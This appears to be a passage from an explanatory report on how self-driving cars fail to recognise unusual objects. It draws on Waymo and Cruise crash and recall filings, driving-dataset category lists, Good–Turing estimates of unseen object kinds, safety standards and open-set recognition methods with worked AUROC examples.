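The collisions continued after the update. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Austin hit a hanging chain at 8 mph (NHTSA *Report 30270-11805*). Other crash reports from that year describe cars hitting chains in Phoenix and Tempe in April and in Los Angeles in June. These four collisions can't be compared directly with the 16 in the previous two years, because the fleet was growing quickly and the reporting rules changed. NHTSA put the fleet at 3,871 vehicles in a 2026 recall over closed construction zones. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety,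 companies originally had to report any physical contact, but the order set thresholds from 16 June 2025. Some light contacts with chains may therefore no longer appear in the federal data.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

The best-documented of these crashes, and the most harmful, happened in San Francisco at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A pedestrian was crossing a street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

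Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the findings with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a single timeline from this material. The main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her, were:

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
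| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The Cruise software loses track of her; later detections are intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | About 19 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
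| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car moves off again |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software had detected, classified and tracked her correctly. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only against the Cruise car's route, and Exponent found that it did not account for the Nissan possibly hitting her. It did not predict that she might end up back in the lane she had just left.

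After the impact, the software could no longer follow her reliably as she tumbled over the Nissan. It registered her as an unknown object, which it did not track accurately, and then as a patch of "occupied space" in front of the car. The car braked for the occupied space. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) counts the braking among the things that went right, because Cruise had designed the system to treat an unidentified object in its path as a possible pedestrian. This default was more cautious than the one Uber had given its "other" category.

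The car still braked too late to slow by more than half a mile per hour before the impact. Whether it could have avoided her is disputed. Cruise wrote in its public summary that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had commanded braking by the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. That would have required an instant reaction, and Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

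Koopman's criticism starts earlier, when the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking across its lane. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. He argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that a slower car would have had more time when she came back into the lane. The software was right that she would leave the lane, but speeding up left very little margin for anything that might happen to her in the next one.

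The worst of what the car did to the pedestrian happened after it had stopped. Cruise's collision software sorted whatever the car had hit into two groups: motor vehicles or other large objects, and vulnerable road users. It put anything it could not classify into the second group, so it was already responding as if the car had hit a person. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent classification of the pedestrian as a contributing factor in what the car did next.

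The car's software had calculated the person's position incorrectly. It determined where an impact had occurred from the object's track in the moments just before. In those moments she was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidars used for this. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact it classified as less severe.

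The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not accept the spot as a place to stop, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Her lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that the training data had not included legs sticking out from under the vehicle.

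The car stopped dragging the woman because its software mistook a difference in wheel rotation for a fault, not because it recognised a person. Her body was resisting the car's movement, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Koopman notes that without the stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

This crash involved three of the four kinds of failure. Her legs under the car were an unusual view of a listed category, the software dropped her track although it still had some data on her, and the lidars could hardly register her close to the bumper. More training images of legs might have helped with the first failure, but they would not have corrected the recorded point of impact, which came from the tracker and was already wrong before her legs appeared under the car.

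Koopman argues that the car already had enough information to justify staying still until a remote operator had looked. It had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, had lost her, and had then hit something it presumed to be a person. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already dragging her. Exponent also found that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

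Cruise filed recall 23E-086 in November 2023, covering 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise's description of the defect: after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could try to pull over when it should have remained stationary. Cruise said that the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision that night. NHTSA's summary mentions no change to how the software tracks a person whom another car has just hit, so the update may not have fixed that part of the failure. Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025.

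### How far the filings support a pattern

In three of the four cases, the software had registered something but was wrong about one of its properties: the pickup's motion, the pole's solidity and the pedestrian's position. It is unclear whether the case of the chains fits this pattern. NHTSA also reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five were collisions, and NHTSA found that the car had taken avoiding action in all five, so it must have registered something each time.

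Categories may still have played a part. Only the Cruise investigation examined the labels, and it ruled them out as a cause only of the car's behaviour after the impact. Waymo's three filings do not mention labels, so they do not rule out that the software classified the pole as a plant or the chain as a shadow.

Manufacturers write the recall reports, which are a few pages long. All three of Waymo's list the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". NHTSA had asked Waymo for much more, including an explanation of the system's decisions in each incident and video synchronised with the paths the system had predicted. It also told Waymo how to request confidential treatment for its answers. NHTSA may therefore have the details needed to distinguish a failure of detection from a failure of response, but the recall reports do not include them.

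Cruise's conduct is a reason to be cautious about company accounts in general. According to Koopman, its first two mandatory crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and large parts of the technical analysis are redacted in the public version of its report. Koopman advises readers to assume that the material presents Cruise as favourably as possible. On that assumption, the findings that embarrassed the company, including that the car wrongly registered a side impact and that a human driver would have stayed put, deserve more trust than the finding that the first impact might have been unavoidable.

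These cases are also a small and selective sample. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA ended its investigation without further action, citing the recalls for the pole and the barriers. By then it had collected 109 reports of crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The two recalls describe a total of 17 collisions, so most of the crashes have no published explanation, even a limited one. The choice of vehicles also matters, because Waymo and Cruise fitted their cars with several types of sensor, and a large solid object seldom goes undetected by all of them. In a car that relies on cameras alone, a larger share of the failures could involve objects that the system never registered.

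## How are the categories chosen, and can the list ever be complete?

Recall filings rarely reveal which categories a manufacturer's software uses. The closest public equivalents are the category lists of driving datasets, which contain recorded street scenes with objects that people have outlined and labelled. Models learn their categories from these labels, so the people who write the labelling instructions decide much of the range of objects a model can identify.

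The lists vary widely in length, even though they all describe ordinary streets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 categories for camera images from 50 cities, most of them German. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) defines 23 for scenes that cars with cameras, radar and lidar recorded in Boston and Singapore. It also counts 152 categories in Vistas, a worldwide collection of street photographs, but only four in Waymo Open, which Waymo introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019). *Argoverse 2* (2023), from the self-driving company Argo AI, has 26.

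| Dataset | Categories | Treatment of rarer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 30, of which 19 count in the benchmark | Labelled, but ignored in training and scoring |
| nuScenes | 23, reduced to 10 for detection and 7 for tracking | Labelled, then removed |
| Waymo Open | 4: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signs | No categories of their own |
| Argoverse 2 | 26 | Some have their own, such as wheelchairs and dogs; "wheeled device" covers scooters and the like |

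These are research datasets, and the software in cars on the road may use a different list. Waymo's recall filings describe special behaviour around school buses and public buses, so its cars must distinguish more than four types of object.

Cordts and colleagues chose the Cityscapes categories by how often they appeared, how relevant they were to the application, how much work they took to label, and whether they matched earlier datasets. Labour was a serious constraint because finely labelling one image took more than an hour and a half. Frequency and relevance can conflict. Guard rails are rare in inner cities, so the benchmark leaves them out, although a car needs to avoid them.

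### How labelling rules and minimum counts shape a model

Each category needs a rule for borderline cases. Otherwise, two people could label the same scene differently, and the model would learn from contradictory examples. In Cityscapes, a "person" is anyone who would mainly rely on their legs to move, and the definition explicitly includes people pushing a bicycle. That rule, published two years before the crash in Tempe, would have made Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. A "rider" is anyone who relies on a device to move, such as a motorcycle, a horse, a skateboard or a wheelchair.

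Cordts and colleagues tested for such contradictions by having different people label the same 30 images. The labels matched for 96% of the pixels. But roads, buildings and cars fill most of a street image, so this figure is weak evidence of how consistently people label rare objects.

Cityscapes also has several catch-all labels, grouped under "void". One of them, "dynamic", covers movable things that fit no other category, such as animals, luggage, pushchairs and movable bins. Another, "static", covers fixed things like the backs of traffic signs, as well as anything too distant or too hidden to identify. Whether an object can move is among the most useful facts for driving, but models trained on Cityscapes never learn this distinction because training and scoring both skip every void pixel. A trained model still has to give each pixel of a dog one of the 19 remaining labels, and the benchmark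 does not check which one.

For the nuScenes detection task, Caesar and colleagues merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Their labellers marked every object twice a second in scenes lasting 20 seconds, so an object that stays in view for a whole scene adds about 40 annotations. To reach 10,000, a category needs the equivalent of 250 such objects across the dataset's 1,000 scenes. Traffic cones can reach that total quickly because they tend to stand in rows. Animals, debris, ambulances, wheelchairs and pushchairs are missing from the final ten categories, even though the team had picked some scenes because they contained ambulances or animals.

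nuScenes gives a wheelchair and the person in it a single label, "wheelchair", which the detection task then deletes. If a detector correctly reports a person there, it will usually find no labelled pedestrian to match, so the benchmark will count the detection as a false alarm. Caesar and colleagues mention an exemption from this penalty only for bicycle racks. A detector trained on the ten remaining categories also learns to treat wheelchairs as background, like the giraffes in the opening section.

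A category kept on the list may still have too few examples. Caesar and colleagues tested a lidar-based detector using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. The detector scored 68.4 on cars and 59.7 on pedestrians, the two most common categories, but 4.1 on construction vehicles, which are rare and also vary widely in size and shape. The same detector scored about 1 on bicycles, but about 30 when the test counted only those on mapped roads and pavements. Collecting more examples would therefore help some weak categories more than others.

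### A flat list and a hierarchy

In all the benchmarks above, a model chooses from a flat list, with every category at the same level. In a hierarchy, each category belongs to a broader one. A deer, for example, is an animal, an animal is a movable object, and a movable object is an object. When the evidence is too weak for the specific label, the system can use a broader one.

Consider someone crossing the road on a motorised suitcase, a piece of luggage that its owner can sit on and ride. Suppose that no training image contained one, and that the system reports a label only when its share reaches 50%. With invented numbers, the classifier's output might look like this:

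| Category | Share | Broader category |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 40% | Person |
| Cyclist | 28% | Person |
| Motorcyclist | 17% | Person |
| Traffic cone | 10% | Street equipment |
| Car | 5% | Vehicle |

With the flat list, the best label has 40%, which is below the threshold, so the system reports nothing. If the developers lowered the threshold, the system would report a pedestrian, and path prediction would use walking speed for an object that may be moving twice as fast. With the hierarchy, the system adds up the shares of the three types of person and reports "person" at 85%. Path prediction can then use behaviour that holds for people in general, who may turn at any moment and may be moving faster than a walk. The planner can also treat the object as a person the car must not hit, whatever they are riding on.

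The broader label is also steadier. If the top category alternated between pedestrian and cyclist from one frame to the next, "person" would still apply, so the system would not need to discard the tracking history. This would have helped less with Uber's labels for Herzberg, because "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" have no common parent more specific than "movable object", though even that label would have been better than treating her as stationary.

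The method works only if the classifier spreads probability across related categories. If it gave the suitcase rider a 90% probability of being a traffic cone, adding up the shares would not help, and networks can assign probabilities that high to objects unlike anything in their training data. Broader categories in a hierarchy also carry less detail. "Movable object" covers both a deer and an empty shopping trolley, so a car that treats both as likely to leap into the road will often slow down unnecessarily for trolleys.

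### Grouping by looks or by consequences

Designers have to decide which categories share a parent. Grouping by appearance makes classification easier, because similar-looking objects produce similar features. But it can give odd results on the road, such as grouping a child in an animal costume with animals, or a cyclist painted on the back of a van with real cyclists. Grouping by consequences puts together objects that call for the same response from the car, even when they look nothing alike.

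The Cityscapes labels for people are a compromise between the two. The rule about legs concerns how a person moves, which matters for prediction. But it groups wheelchair users with motorcyclists, even though wheelchair users usually move at about walking speed and often use the pavement. A rule based on speed would have grouped them with pedestrians.

A scheme based entirely on consequences could omit object names. It might classify each object only by whether it can move by itself, whether it is solid enough to cause damage, and whether it is a person. These three yes-or-no questions produce at most eight groups, and every object belongs in one of them, so the list is complete by construction. Where the system cannot answer a question, the designers can make the more dangerous answer the default.

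The system then makes its mistakes when it answers the questions instead of when it names objects. Waymo's software used a property of this kind, the damage score, and set it too low for a utility pole. The questions can also leave out something important. Smoke drifting across a road cannot move by itself in the relevant sense, is not solid and is not a person, so the scheme above would let a car drive into it, even though the smoke might hide a stopped fire engine. A fourth question, about whether the car can see what lies behind an object, would deal with smoke, but nobody can be sure that four questions will always be enough.

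Most practical schemes will probably combine names with properties, because a correct name gives much more information than properties do. A car that recognises a bus can predict that it will pull out from a stop, which the answers to the three questions would not show. These schemes will also need several catch-all categories for objects without a name, like Zhang and colleagues' "unknown animal". The movable and fixed parts of "void" in Cityscapes would be two more if anyone trained a model to use them.

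### The long tail

A harder problem for a list of named kinds is the long tail of objects in the world. A few kinds of object make up most of what a car encounters, and an enormous number of others each appear very rarely. In nuScenes, the most common category has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common, ambulances. In KITTI, an older dataset with eight categories, the ratio is 36. The longer nuScenes list includes rarer kinds of object, but it is still incomplete.

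Driving records can give an estimate of how much of the tail a fleet has yet to meet. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking work, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate says that the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is roughly

$$P_{\text{unseen}} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of encounters so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters with unusual objects, and 30 kinds, such as an escaped ostrich and a runaway hot-dog cart, appeared once each. The estimate is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%, so about one in 333 future encounters should be with a kind of object the fleet has never recorded.

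Kinds seen only once are the ones to count because an encounter, had it happened last, would have introduced a new kind only if no other encounter involved that kind. This is true of 30 of the 10,000 encounters, so if future encounters are like past ones, the next has about a 0.3% chance of involving a new kind.

Adding the ostrich and the hot-dog cart to the category list does not reduce the 0.3%, because they already count as seen in that estimate. Only more encounters can reduce it, and they do so slowly when many kinds are rare. If 1,000 rare kinds each account for one encounter in 100,000, together they make up 1% of the total. After 10,000 encounters, a fleet will have met about 95 of them, and the other 905 still make up 0.9% of future encounters. After 100,000 encounters, about 370 kinds are still missing and make up 0.37%, so ten times as much driving has reduced the chance of meeting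 a new kind by only about 60%.

The estimate assumes that each encounter is an independent draw from the same mixture, but a fleet's encounters are often not independent. If ten robotaxis pass the same mattress in one morning and each records it, its kind counts as seen ten times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. The same happens if the perception system fails to report some unfamiliar objects, because kinds that nobody recorded cannot appear in $N_1$. The estimate also depends on what people choose to count as a kind. If every animal is one kind, an ostrich no longer counts as new, and the estimate falls even though the objects on the road are the same. For the same reason, broad categories get closer to completeness than narrow ones.

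The assumption of a single mixture fails in a new city. The 0.3% applies to the next encounter on the streets where the fleet collected its data. If the fleet collected data in Phoenix and then expands to Boston, it will meet snow ploughs, trams and people in heavy winter clothing in proportions that can't be estimated from the Phoenix records, and the chance of a surprise in the first weeks could be many times higher. Winter can also change the mixture for a fleet that stays in one city. Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow, so counts from Cityscapes can't be used to estimate the chance of a surprise in either. A company entering a new area has to start a separate count there, and it has the least data at the start, when the risk is highest.

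### What two safety standards ask about unknowns

Two safety standards for automated vehicles assume that developers cannot list everything in advance. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups, based on whether developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

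A chain across a car park entrance illustrates how a scenario moves between the groups. Before anyone at a company realises that its cars may not stop for chains, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. Once engineers notice the problem, the scenario is known and hazardous. After they change the software and show that the cars stop reliably, it is known and not hazardous. The fourth group, unknown and not hazardous, contains all the scenarios that nobody has thought of but that a car would handle safely.

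Under the standard, developers should shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can test known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to search for unknown ones, for instance by driving in varied conditions and simulating unusual combinations, and then argue from the results that few remain. A Good–Turing estimate could support that argument, but it measures only how often something new turns up. If one new kind in a hundred is dangerous to the car or to others, a surprise rate of 0.3% means one dangerous surprise in about 33,000 encounters, but the share of new kinds that are dangerous is much harder to estimate than the surprise rate.

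The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020 and written largely by Philip Koopman, requires a company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It does not prescribe a list of categories or a number of test miles. The company has to state its assumptions, including those about what its vehicles may encounter, and explain how it will find out if they are wrong. It does this with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once vehicles are on the road. For example, if the company claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, a suitable indicator would be how often a car passes one with its stop arm out. When the indicator exceeds its limit, the company has to revise the argument as well as the software.

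Both standards allow an incomplete list if the developer can show that objects outside it are rare or that the vehicle behaves safely when it encounters one. This is hard to show before the gaps have caused harm.

### Does it work to add each case after a failure?

Developers often learn about a gap from an incident and then add the missing case. Waymo's recalls from late 2025 and 2026 are a useful test of how well a company closes a known gap this way. But they concern scenes and traffic rules much more than missing object categories, so they can't be used to judge whether a longer list of objects would have helped.

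US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had stopped or slowed for these buses and then driven on too early. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses and public buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. In an earlier incident summary, NHTSA described a car that stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, near students who were getting off.

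The feature was not new. According to Waymo, the problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. In ISO 21448's terms, a change to one component moved a known scenario from the safe group back to the hazardous one. A longer category list would not have prevented this, because the cars had recognised the buses well enough to stop for them.

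Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software by 17 November. With the new software, the vehicles no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while it was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a different cause from the one Waymo had already corrected. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers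 also passed the bus illegally.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the correction had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the new software was fully installed. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

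The fact that most of the incidents came after the correction is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while the period afterwards included most of a school year. The correction could therefore have prevented many incidents and still been followed by more than came before it. It was not entirely successful, however, since some incidents still occurred. Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. If accurate, this suggests that later changes did more than the recall itself.

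The available counts measure different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to a single software fault. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about a letter listing 19 documented incidents, a figure the press attributes to the Austin school district. Bot Mutiny found eight Austin citations in NHTSA's summary of the query. None of these counts comes with the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, so none can give a failure rate.

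Two other recalls followed in the spring and summer of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Here too, the software had detected the hazard but did not respond strongly enough.

The June recall comes closer to a failure of recognition. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway construction zones and continued at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona since early April, in which cars drove past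 signs closing a ramp or into lanes where work was under way. A fleet's encounters are rarely independent, and five of these incidents happened on a single day, 19 April, according to the part of the filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

A detector could correctly label every object in a construction zone and still miss that together they mean the lane is closed. Cones, barriers, signs and workers are all familiar, and nuScenes has a category for each except signs. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of the recall summary. Staying off freeways protected the cars from every construction zone there, including types the engineers had not thought of,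 and no added category could have done the same.

Police officers' hand signals raise the same difficulty. Caesar and colleagues' labellers marked police officers and construction workers separately, but the detection task merges both into "pedestrian". A model trained on the merged labels cannot identify a person in the road as an officer directing traffic. Restoring the "police officer" category would be a start, but the car would also need to read the gesture and give an officer's signal priority over a green light, and neither ability comes from the category list.

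Adding cases after failures is useful because Waymo can update its whole fleet within days, whereas a human driver who learns to wait for a school bus teaches nobody else. But developers using this method add a case only after an incident, and the August 2025 release shows that a car can fail at a case it once handled properly. Developers therefore need to retest every added case before each release, even when the release seems unrelated to that case.

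## How can a classifier be made to answer "none of these"?

Developers can add cases after failures, but a car will still meet objects outside its categories. To answer "none of these", its classifier needs a score for how familiar an object looks and a threshold below which it gives that answer. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. Most work on an already trained network, so they are easy to add, but they are also limited by whatever that network failed to learn.

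### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). In their example, a classifier learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a boundary between them. It then labels anything on the dogs' side as a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training set, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labeled a dog.

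Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training data open space. Open-space risk is the share of what the classifier accepts that lies in this region:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a dog and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains the open space and the training dogs, which keeps the volumes finite. If the classifier accepts 50 units of volume and 45 of them are far from any training dog, its open-space risk is 90%.

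A classifier could bring this risk to zero by accepting only images almost identical to its training dogs, but it would then reject most new dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that minimises a sum:

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

$R_E$ is the ordinary error on the training data, and $\lambda_r$ is its weight. Suppose a tighter boundary cuts the open-space risk from 90% to 37.5% but raises the ordinary error from 2% to 6%. The tight boundary has the lower total when $\lambda_r = 1$ (0.44, compared with 0.92 for the loose one), but the loose boundary has the lower total when $\lambda_r = 20$ (1.30, compared with 1.58).

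The ratio treats every unit of open space as equally risky, because nobody has data on where the unknown objects will fall. Real ones are spread unevenly, since many have wheels, legs or painted panels, like the objects on the list, and so land close to them. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition. The later methods, few of which compute it, are in effect different guesses about where open space begins.

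### How the main methods score familiarity

The simplest method rejects an object if the softmax share of its top category is too low, say under 70%. This often works as well as far more elaborate methods, but it can't separate the two images from the opening section, which both came out as 63% car although one of them matched nothing on the list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a low share shows that the classifier can't decide which listed label fits best, not whether any of them fits.

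An energy score keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, define it, in the notation used earlier for softmax, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy is low when at least one category has a high score. The two images that softmax could not tell apart have energies of −2.5 and +2.5. A related method, the maximum logit score, applies a threshold to the highest raw score. Both methods fail when an unknown object happens to have the features that the network relies on. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has some feature that separates the two animals.

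OpenMax, as described in Sun and Dong's *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), adds an explicit "unknown" score. For each category, it averages the network's internal activations over the training images and measures how far each image lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. OpenMax uses this curve to estimate how unusual a new image's distance would be for a member of the category. It lowers the category's score accordingly and uses the reductions to build the "unknown" score. It rejects the image if "unknown" scores highest or if the best listed category falls below a threshold. Since the curve depends on the most unusual training images, a few mislabelled ones could stretch it and make OpenMax accept objects that don't belong to the category. According to Sun and Dong, many later methods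 dropped extreme-value scores because they take a lot of computation.

Other methods use the distance itself. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

In this formula, $\phi(x)$ stands for the image's features and $\mu_c$ for the average features of category $c$. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot. Distance methods fail when the network has never learned the features that distinguish the unknown object from the known categories. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used this distance to flag dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the distance did barely better than guessing.

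Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild images, on the assumption that it will rebuild familiar things more accurately. But an unfamiliar plain grey box may be easy to rebuild, while a familiar but cluttered street is hard. Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have a similar problem. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models rated unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

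The last family of methods trains the network on examples of unknown objects. In outlier exposure, developers add a collection of miscellaneous images and train the network to divide its softmax shares equally among the categories for each one. The network learns to give low confidence to objects that resemble those in the collection, so whether it does the same for a mattress depends on what the collection contained.

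### One object, three verdicts

A hypothetical case shows how these methods can give different results. A portable toilet that fell off a lorry is lying in the road. Further on, a person is pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe. The classifier's only categories are car, pedestrian and bicycle.

| | Portable toilet | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for car, pedestrian, bicycle | 1.5, −3.0, −3.5 | −1.0, 7.0, 6.8 |
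| Top softmax share (accept above 70%) | 98%: accept as car | 55%: reject |
| Energy (accept below −4) | −1.5: reject | −7.6: accept |
| Distance to nearest category (accept below 3.5) | 3.1: accept as car | 2.4: accept as pedestrian |

The toilet's score for "car" is low, but its other two scores are so much lower that softmax assigns "car" nearly all the probability. The toilet's broad, flat panels also put it fairly close to the cars in feature space. Only the energy score reflects how weak the match is. The person with the bicycle matches two categories strongly, so softmax splits the probability between them, and the softmax method rejects someone who is plainly a pedestrian.

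Combining the methods still leaves errors. If the car rejects an object whenever any method does, it correctly rejects the toilet but also rejects the pedestrian. A majority vote recognises the pedestrian but labels the toilet a car, so path prediction may forecast that the toilet will drive away.

### What a high benchmark score can hide

Researchers usually compare these methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen known object gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) write it this way in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. A perfect method gets 100% and guessing gets 50%. The distance score in the dog experiment got 53.7%.

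Suppose a classifier gives 20 known objects and 5 unknown ones familiarity scores from 0 to 100. The unknown objects score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Eighteen of the known objects score above 60, and the other two score 35 and 15. Pairing each known object with each unknown one gives 100 pairs. The known object scores higher in all 90 pairs involving the eighteen, in three involving the object at 35, and in one involving the object at 15. That is 94 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 94%.

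AUROC is usually reported with FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95%. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of known objects, then measure the share of unknown objects it also accepts. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 known objects means accepting everything from 35 upwards. That includes the unknown objects at 40 and 50, so FPR95 is 40% even though the AUROC is 94%.

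Some researchers reverse the measure by fixing the detection rate for unknown objects at 95%. FPR95 is then the share of known objects that the system wrongly flags as unknown, which for a car is the false-alarm rate. With only five unknown objects, the system must detect all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold must be above 50. The system then also flags two of the 20 known objects, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

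Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects an hour and one of them is unknown. A false-alarm rate of 10% produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. Even an AUROC of 99% may not be enough. If the scores of known and unknown objects follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% at 95% detection, or about 50 false alarms an hour. As Fang and colleagues note, AUROC does not depend on how common unknown objects are, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when AUROC is high. A car could ignore alarms that last only a frame or two, but a known object that looks unusual, such as a strangely painted lorry, will probably cause a false alarm in every frame.

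### Do more accurate classifiers reject better?

*Open-Set Recognition*, by Sagar Vaze and three colleagues at Oxford, found that networks that were better at classifying their own categories also tended to be better at noticing anything else. They trained a small network with three methods on standard image collections, each time holding back some categories as unknowns. The correlation between accuracy on the known categories and AUROC on the unknown ones was 0.95.

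Part of that figure probably comes from pooling easy and difficult collections, because handwritten digits are easier both to classify and to reject than small photographs of 200 kinds of object. The team's larger test avoids this problem by using networks of many designs, all trained or fine-tuned on the same 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The hard unknowns were another 1,000 categories close in meaning to the known ones, and the easy unknowns were 1,000 distant ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy set. Among ResNets, a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

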